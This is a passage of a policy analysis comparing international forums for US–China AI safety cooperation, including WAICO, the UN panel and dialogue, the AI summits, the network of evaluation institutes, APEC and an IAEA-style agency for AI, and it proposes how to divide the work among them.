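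She could also test an idea on people who could reject it. If she thinks Chinese developers would accept a common form for reporting incidents, she can show ten of them a draft and see which fields they cross out. They may be more honest over dinner than on a panel. The 2025 early-warning workshop had a useful format because it was held alongside the conference, under the Chatham House Rule, with foreign co-hosts who could shape the agenda.

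Writing a joint text works better at a smaller meeting than the World AI Conference. On 18–19 May 2026, scientists met in Singapore for an exchange devoted entirely to AI safety, which led to the new edition of the Singapore Consensus. The Singapore AI Safety Institute lists Meserole, whose organisation represents American developers, alongside the senior Chinese scientists on the steering committee. The contributors had lead writers and one defined document to produce, and there was no trade exhibition next door. Meeting in Singapore also means American participants don't have to explain why they are attending an event that Chinese ministries host.

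The tests belong in laboratories, where each side can run them on its own machines and repeat a disputed result. A warning about an escaped agent could come at any time, so it has to go through the incident channel that the US and China have agreed to set up. A researcher who wants promises from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind will have to seek them where those companies send people with the authority to make them. In the summer of 2026, the companies sent those people to Évian rather than Shanghai.

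## WAICO, the United Nations and the AI summits as hosts

A proposal made at the World AI Conference needs an institution to work on it for the rest of the year. China founded one, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2026, but the United States and its allies have not joined. China and the United States both belong to the United Nations, which has almost no one who can test a model. A network of government AI safety institutes has experienced testers but no Chinese member. No forum has everything joint safety work needs, so officials and researchers have to divide the work among several.

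### What WAICO is meant to do

WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai. Its founding agreement is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to steer the technology in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

Governments have described mostly technical and economic tasks for WAICO. Interfax, quoting the office of a Russian deputy prime minister, lists three main functions: aligning technical standards, making AI products from different countries work together, and encouraging open-source development. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists the same three functions and includes "safe, ethical, and trustworthy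 AI solutions" among the objectives. Common standards could include safety tests, but neither list mentions dangerous abilities, incident reports or limits on what companies may release. Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) adds joint research and more equal access to the technology.

According to Zakon.kz, Kazakhstan's draft act for joining WAICO limits the organization's work on AI to civilian purposes. If that is right, governments could not use WAICO to negotiate about AI in weapons.

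Chinese officials talk most about capacity building, which means giving poorer countries the skills and equipment to use and regulate AI themselves. According to *中國成立世界人工智能合作組織29國參與* (吳, 2026), Foreign Minister Wang Yi told his Pakistani counterpart that WAICO should let developing countries benefit equally and prevent an "intelligence divide". Xi Jinping has promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries over five years. In November, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun did not mention safety tests when he again said that the focus would be practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South (Yicai, 2026).

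China's official summary of WAICO describes no council, secretariat, voting rule, formula for contributions or terms for observers. These details should be in the agreement itself, which Russia's foreign ministry has published, according to Klerk.ru. A government considering joining should look first at the funding. If China pays most of the budget and supplies most of the staff, it will have far more influence than the other members, even if each has one vote.

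### Who has signed, and what has happened since

China's foreign ministry named only five of the other 28 original signatories in its English notice. 360.ru, which cites the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, names them all:

- Asia: Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan
- Africa: Algeria, Cameroon, Congo (without saying which of the two), Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa and Zambia
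- Latin America: Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua and Venezuela
- Europe: Belarus, Russia and Serbia

This list is unofficial, but it matches the count of 12 Asian and ten African countries in Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records the signings. By November Guo counted 38 founding members and invited others to join.

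None of the first 37 signatories belongs to the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. India and Singapore are not among them either, although both have important AI industries and good reasons to keep talking to Beijing.

WAICO's members do not form a closed bloc. Three weeks before it signed the WAICO agreement, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. Brazil and Kenya took part in the G7 summit in Évian as partner countries.

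The day after the first signing, China's planning commission and foreign ministry met the signatories to discuss industrial cooperation and how to set up WAICO, according to 每日新闻摘录's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026). The Standing Committee of China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November 2026, making China the first country to ratify it, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported. Russia's government followed on 18 November and told its foreign ministry to notify China, which keeps the treaty's records, according to Vesti.ru.

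It is unclear whether the treaty is in force. Klerk.ru gives 26 November as the date the agreement takes effect, but gives the same date for the Russian decree accepting it. Only two acceptances are known, which would be very few to bring a treaty with 38 signatories into force. On 9 November Guo was still speaking of turning WAICO into a working organisation. WAICO has no publicly known programme on AI safety.

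### A rival to Western bodies or a complement to the UN

Graylin and colleagues describe two interpretations of WAICO. In the competitive one, China built WAICO to set standards and make poorer countries dependent on its technology before the UN agrees on anything binding, and China benefits from the absence of the major Western democracies. In the complementary one, WAICO would do much the same work as the Global Fund for AI proposed by UN Secretary-General António Guterres, which would help countries get skills, data and affordable computing power. WAICO and the fund could then share programmes.

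Graylin thinks the competitive interpretation is right about China's intentions and the complementary interpretation is right about what WAICO will do. But training can spread standards even if the trainers don't intend to exclude others. If a Zambian regulator learned to assess AI from TC260's framework, she would probably use its list of risks at home, including its treatment of illegal information, and might buy products that Chinese companies had built to comply with the framework. If she had also taken a course in London, she could compare the two. Western governments that dislike Chinese courses therefore have to offer their own.

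Guterres attended the signing. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him calling WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative that Xi proposed in 2023. He added that no handful of countries or companies could govern the technology. His remarks were friendly but did not give WAICO any role in the UN's own work.

WAICO cannot help American and Chinese laboratories compare their tests, because the Americans do not take part in it. It may be more useful when something goes wrong in one of its member countries. If someone in Brazil used a Chinese open-weight model to attack a foreign hospital, a contact office in Brasília that had already worked with Chinese engineers through WAICO could save hours. Graylin and colleagues suggest that Western countries seek observer status or join only the technical work on evaluation, which would give them some influence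 with modest political drawbacks.

### The UN dialogue and its scientific panel

The UN General Assembly's resolution 79/325 (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Brookings calls it the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and civil society.

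The governments had different priorities from the other participants. In written comments sent beforehand by more than 1,500 people and organisations, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. A country with few computers has good reason to ask for computers before it asks for rules on how to control them. But this means that a forum that gives each government an equal voice will tend to spend its time on access, as WAICO does.

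The United States took part in the UN dialogue only at working level. A White House adviser gave a speech about AI adoption and economic growth. China, by contrast, wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

The panel has a three-year mandate and 40 members, two of them Chinese. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 over American opposition. Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the panel. In its preliminary report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind. It also found that about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15% in China.

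The co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. That makes the panel a good place for scientists from rival countries to work together, but it is poorly suited to deciding what a company must do. Some academics argued in Tech Policy Press that the preliminary report did not establish the panel's independence. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, so agreement between the two reports would be weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected groups.

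The UN's telecommunications agency, the ITU, comes closer to practical testing. At the ITU's own summit in Geneva that week, CAICT, the Chinese ministry think tank, launched an initiative asking organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks. The initiative would be more credible if CAICT named the models it tests.

### China at the AI summits

Britain hosted the first of the AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. China sent a vice-minister of science and technology and, like the United States, signed the declaration, which warned of serious and even catastrophic harm from frontier AI. China took no part in a session the next day where Western governments and leading companies discussed testing models before release. The summit's most lasting product was the International AI Safety Report.

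China attended the Seoul summit in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' safety commitments. China signed the final statement of the Paris summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain refused. Both the United States and China endorsed the declaration of the fourth summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

The summits have attracted more signatories as they have paid less attention to safety. The Bletchley declaration, with 29 signatories, dealt mainly with the dangers of frontier models, while the New Delhi declaration, with more than 80, dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Each host chooses the agenda, and no permanent staff check whether anyone kept the promises made at the previous summit. Switzerland, which will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027, has good relations with both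 the United States and China. It could put frontier risks back on the agenda, but it would first have to persuade the US government that this did not mean international regulation.

### The network of safety institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten founding members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

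Its members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results, which no other forum has done. The comparisons show how much a score depends on the tester's choices. In one exercise, they tested how well safeguards worked in ten languages, including Mandarin and Cantonese, but no tester from mainland China took part.

China is not a member of the network, and CnAISDA, its counterpart to foreign safety institutes, did not exist when the network began. Admitting China now would raise awkward questions for both sides. The members would want to know which of CnAISDA's institutions would do the testing and whether the CAC would see the results. One of those institutions, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the American entity list. The British and American institutes, which share sensitive tests with each other, would probably be more cautious with a Chinese member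 present.

The network could start without offering full membership by inviting Chinese evaluators to a single exercise on open-weight models, using published questions and keeping the rest of its work separate. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, and Singapore's institute has already worked with senior Chinese scientists on research priorities, so either could propose the exercise.

### APEC under a Chinese chair

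The Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) has 21 members, including China, the United States, Russia, Japan and Taiwan (as Chinese Taipei). It works by consensus, and its commitments are voluntary. Xi promoted his plan for WAICO at the APEC leaders' meeting in South Korea on 1 November 2025 (Fudan University, *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

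As chair in 2026, China scheduled a meeting of digital and AI ministers for 23 July. The CAC hosted the next day's AI forum, so a foreign official could meet the Chinese regulator there more easily than at the World AI Conference. The organisers expected a ministerial statement and an initiative on AI development. The rest of the week's programme covered data, industry and public understanding of AI, and none of its events had safety as its title.

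APEC has the advantage that American officials attend even when they distrust the UN. President Trump rejected "globalist" regulation in his November speech to APEC leaders, but a shared list of incident types is not regulation. Trade officials who already agree on customs forms could plausibly agree on one for incidents. Vietnam, which has also signed the WAICO agreement, takes over as APEC chair in 2027.

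### Which forum can do which task

The table compares the forums, including the World AI Conference (WAIC), on five tasks. Secrecy here means the ability to protect test questions, company secrets and unconfirmed reports.

| | Publishing shared science | Agreeing on terms and tests | Running joint evaluations | Reporting incidents | Making binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the task needs | Scientists from both countries, no secrecy, a few writers | Countries with leading developers, little secrecy, experienced testers | Laboratories on both sides, strict secrecy for dangerous skills, many engineers | Every country an incident may reach, secrecy at first, engineers on call | Governments of leading developers, secrecy during inspections, lawyers and inspectors |
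| WAICO | Open work possible, but no Americans and no known staff | Open work possible, but no Americans and no known testers | No American laboratory, secure site or known engineers | 38 countries, but no known secure line or engineers | Treaty members without the US, no known inspectors or secrecy rules |
| UN dialogue and panel | Has all three | Both countries and open work, but few testers | Both countries, but no secure site or laboratory | Nearly every country, but no secure line or engineers on call | Both countries, but no mandate, inspectors or secrecy rules |
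| AI summits | Both countries, open work and the writers of the safety report | Both countries and open work, but no permanent testers | Both countries, but no secure site or engineers | Many countries, but no secure line and nobody on duty | Both countries, but only voluntary texts, no inspectors or secrecy rules |
| Network of institutes | Researchers and open reports, but no Chinese member | Testers and open methods, but no Chinese member | Engineers and some secrecy, but no Chinese laboratory | Engineers and some secrecy, but only ten members | No Chinese member, legal powers or inspectors |
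| APEC | Both countries and open work, but no scientific staff | Both countries and open work, but needs outside testers | Both countries, but no secure site or engineers | 21 members, but no secure line or engineers on call | Both countries, but only voluntary commitments and no inspectors |
| WAIC | Scientists from many countries and open talks, but few editors | Chinese testers and open talks, but few Western testers | Engineers can meet, but have no secure site or shared laboratory | Visitors from many countries, but no secure line and nobody on duty | Officials attend, but have no mandate, inspectors or secrecy rules |

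Joint evaluations are the hardest task to find a host for. The network could run them if a Chinese laboratory took part, whereas the UN would first have to hire engineers and build secure facilities. Incident reports are almost as hard to place, because the channel that the United States and China have agreed to set up would cover only those two countries, and China was not part of the G7 leaders' discussion in Évian about sharing incident information.

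None of these forums makes binding rules on AI that cover both the United States and China. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, has a binding AI convention that the United States helped to draft. China is not among the 11 non-member countries that Council of Europe (2025) lists as having taken part. Other countries can join the convention, but it is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so China is unlikely to want to.

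### An atomic agency for AI models

People in Shanghai told Graylin, unprompted, that they wanted an evaluation standard modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Some thought it could be linked to the UN. He calls this the most concrete opening for multilateral cooperation he came across.

The IAEA's inspectors check that countries without nuclear weapons do not divert uranium or plutonium to make them. Each country declares how much material it has and where. The inspectors measure it, seal containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb, so it has to notice if that much goes missing. Countries that have accepted an additional protocol must also let inspectors visit certain undeclared places, often at a day's notice. If a country breaks its obligations,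 the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

The International Atomic Energy Agency applies its strictest checks to countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. It does not inspect anyone's warheads, and the United States and China, as recognised nuclear powers, choose which civilian sites to open to it. An AI agency would most need to inspect these same two countries, because they lead in AI, and neither has promised to stop development at any level of capability.

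Models are also much harder to measure than plutonium. Plutonium weighs the same no matter who weighs it, while an agent's score changes with its tools and the number of attempts it gets. A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one, because a better tester may later find it. Inspectors can seal a container of uranium, but a model's weights may already have been copied to a thousand computers. Advanced chips are probably the closest thing to plutonium in AI. Inspectors can count them, but the number of chips shows only how large a model a country could train.

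The agency's less famous work is easier to copy. It publishes mostly advisory safety standards for nuclear plants and sends foreign experts to review a plant when a government invites them. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, its members adopted a convention that requires a country to give prompt notice of a nuclear accident that could affect its neighbours. The United States and China are both parties to the convention. The agency also sends swabs to laboratories in several countries under code numbers, so that the analysts do not know where a sample came from. AI evaluators could similarly give American and Chinese laboratories the same unlabelled records of an AI agent's behaviour and compare the scores.

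The people in Shanghai asked for a standard, which doesn't require giving inspectors the right to enter laboratories. Governments could agree on how to test for a dangerous ability, invite reviewers to check whether an institute followed the method, and promise to report accidents. However, this would not stop a company from hiding a dangerous model.

### One way to divide the work

The UN panel should publish the shared science, since it already does so and has members from both countries. Its main weakness is its three-year mandate, which the General Assembly could extend.

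A group of perhaps 20 evaluators from the network's institutes and the Chinese laboratories could write the common terms and tests. Singapore would be the obvious place for them to meet. They would begin with a vocabulary for incidents and published tests of reliability, and APEC's ministers could then recommend these terms and tests for voluntary use. Each laboratory would run the evaluations on its own machines. The engineers could argue about the differences in person each year at the World AI Conference.

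The American and Chinese governments would handle emergencies through their own channel. WAICO and the network could each keep an up-to-date list of whom to call in their member countries, which would cost little. WAICO would also train people to use the common tests, so that a regulator in Lusaka or Phnom Penh could check a model before her government bought it. National governments would still make any binding rules for now. The summit in Geneva could ask companies to account publicly for the promises they made in Seoul.

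Beijing has good reason to reject this arrangement. It founded WAICO partly so that China and developing countries would not have to accept rules written elsewhere, and one of WAICO's stated functions is to align technical standards. Under the arrangement, WAICO would teach tests written in Singapore by a group with many Western members. China could fairly call that the "passive" role that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University has warned against.

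The organisers could answer part of the objection by giving Chinese evaluators half the seats and letting WAICO's members comment before the group adopts anything. That might satisfy Chinese scientists, many of whom want their tests recognised abroad, but it is less likely to satisfy officials who see standards as a source of influence. If those officials have WAICO write separate standards, Kenya, which belongs to both WAICO and the network, could have two different forms for reporting the same accident.
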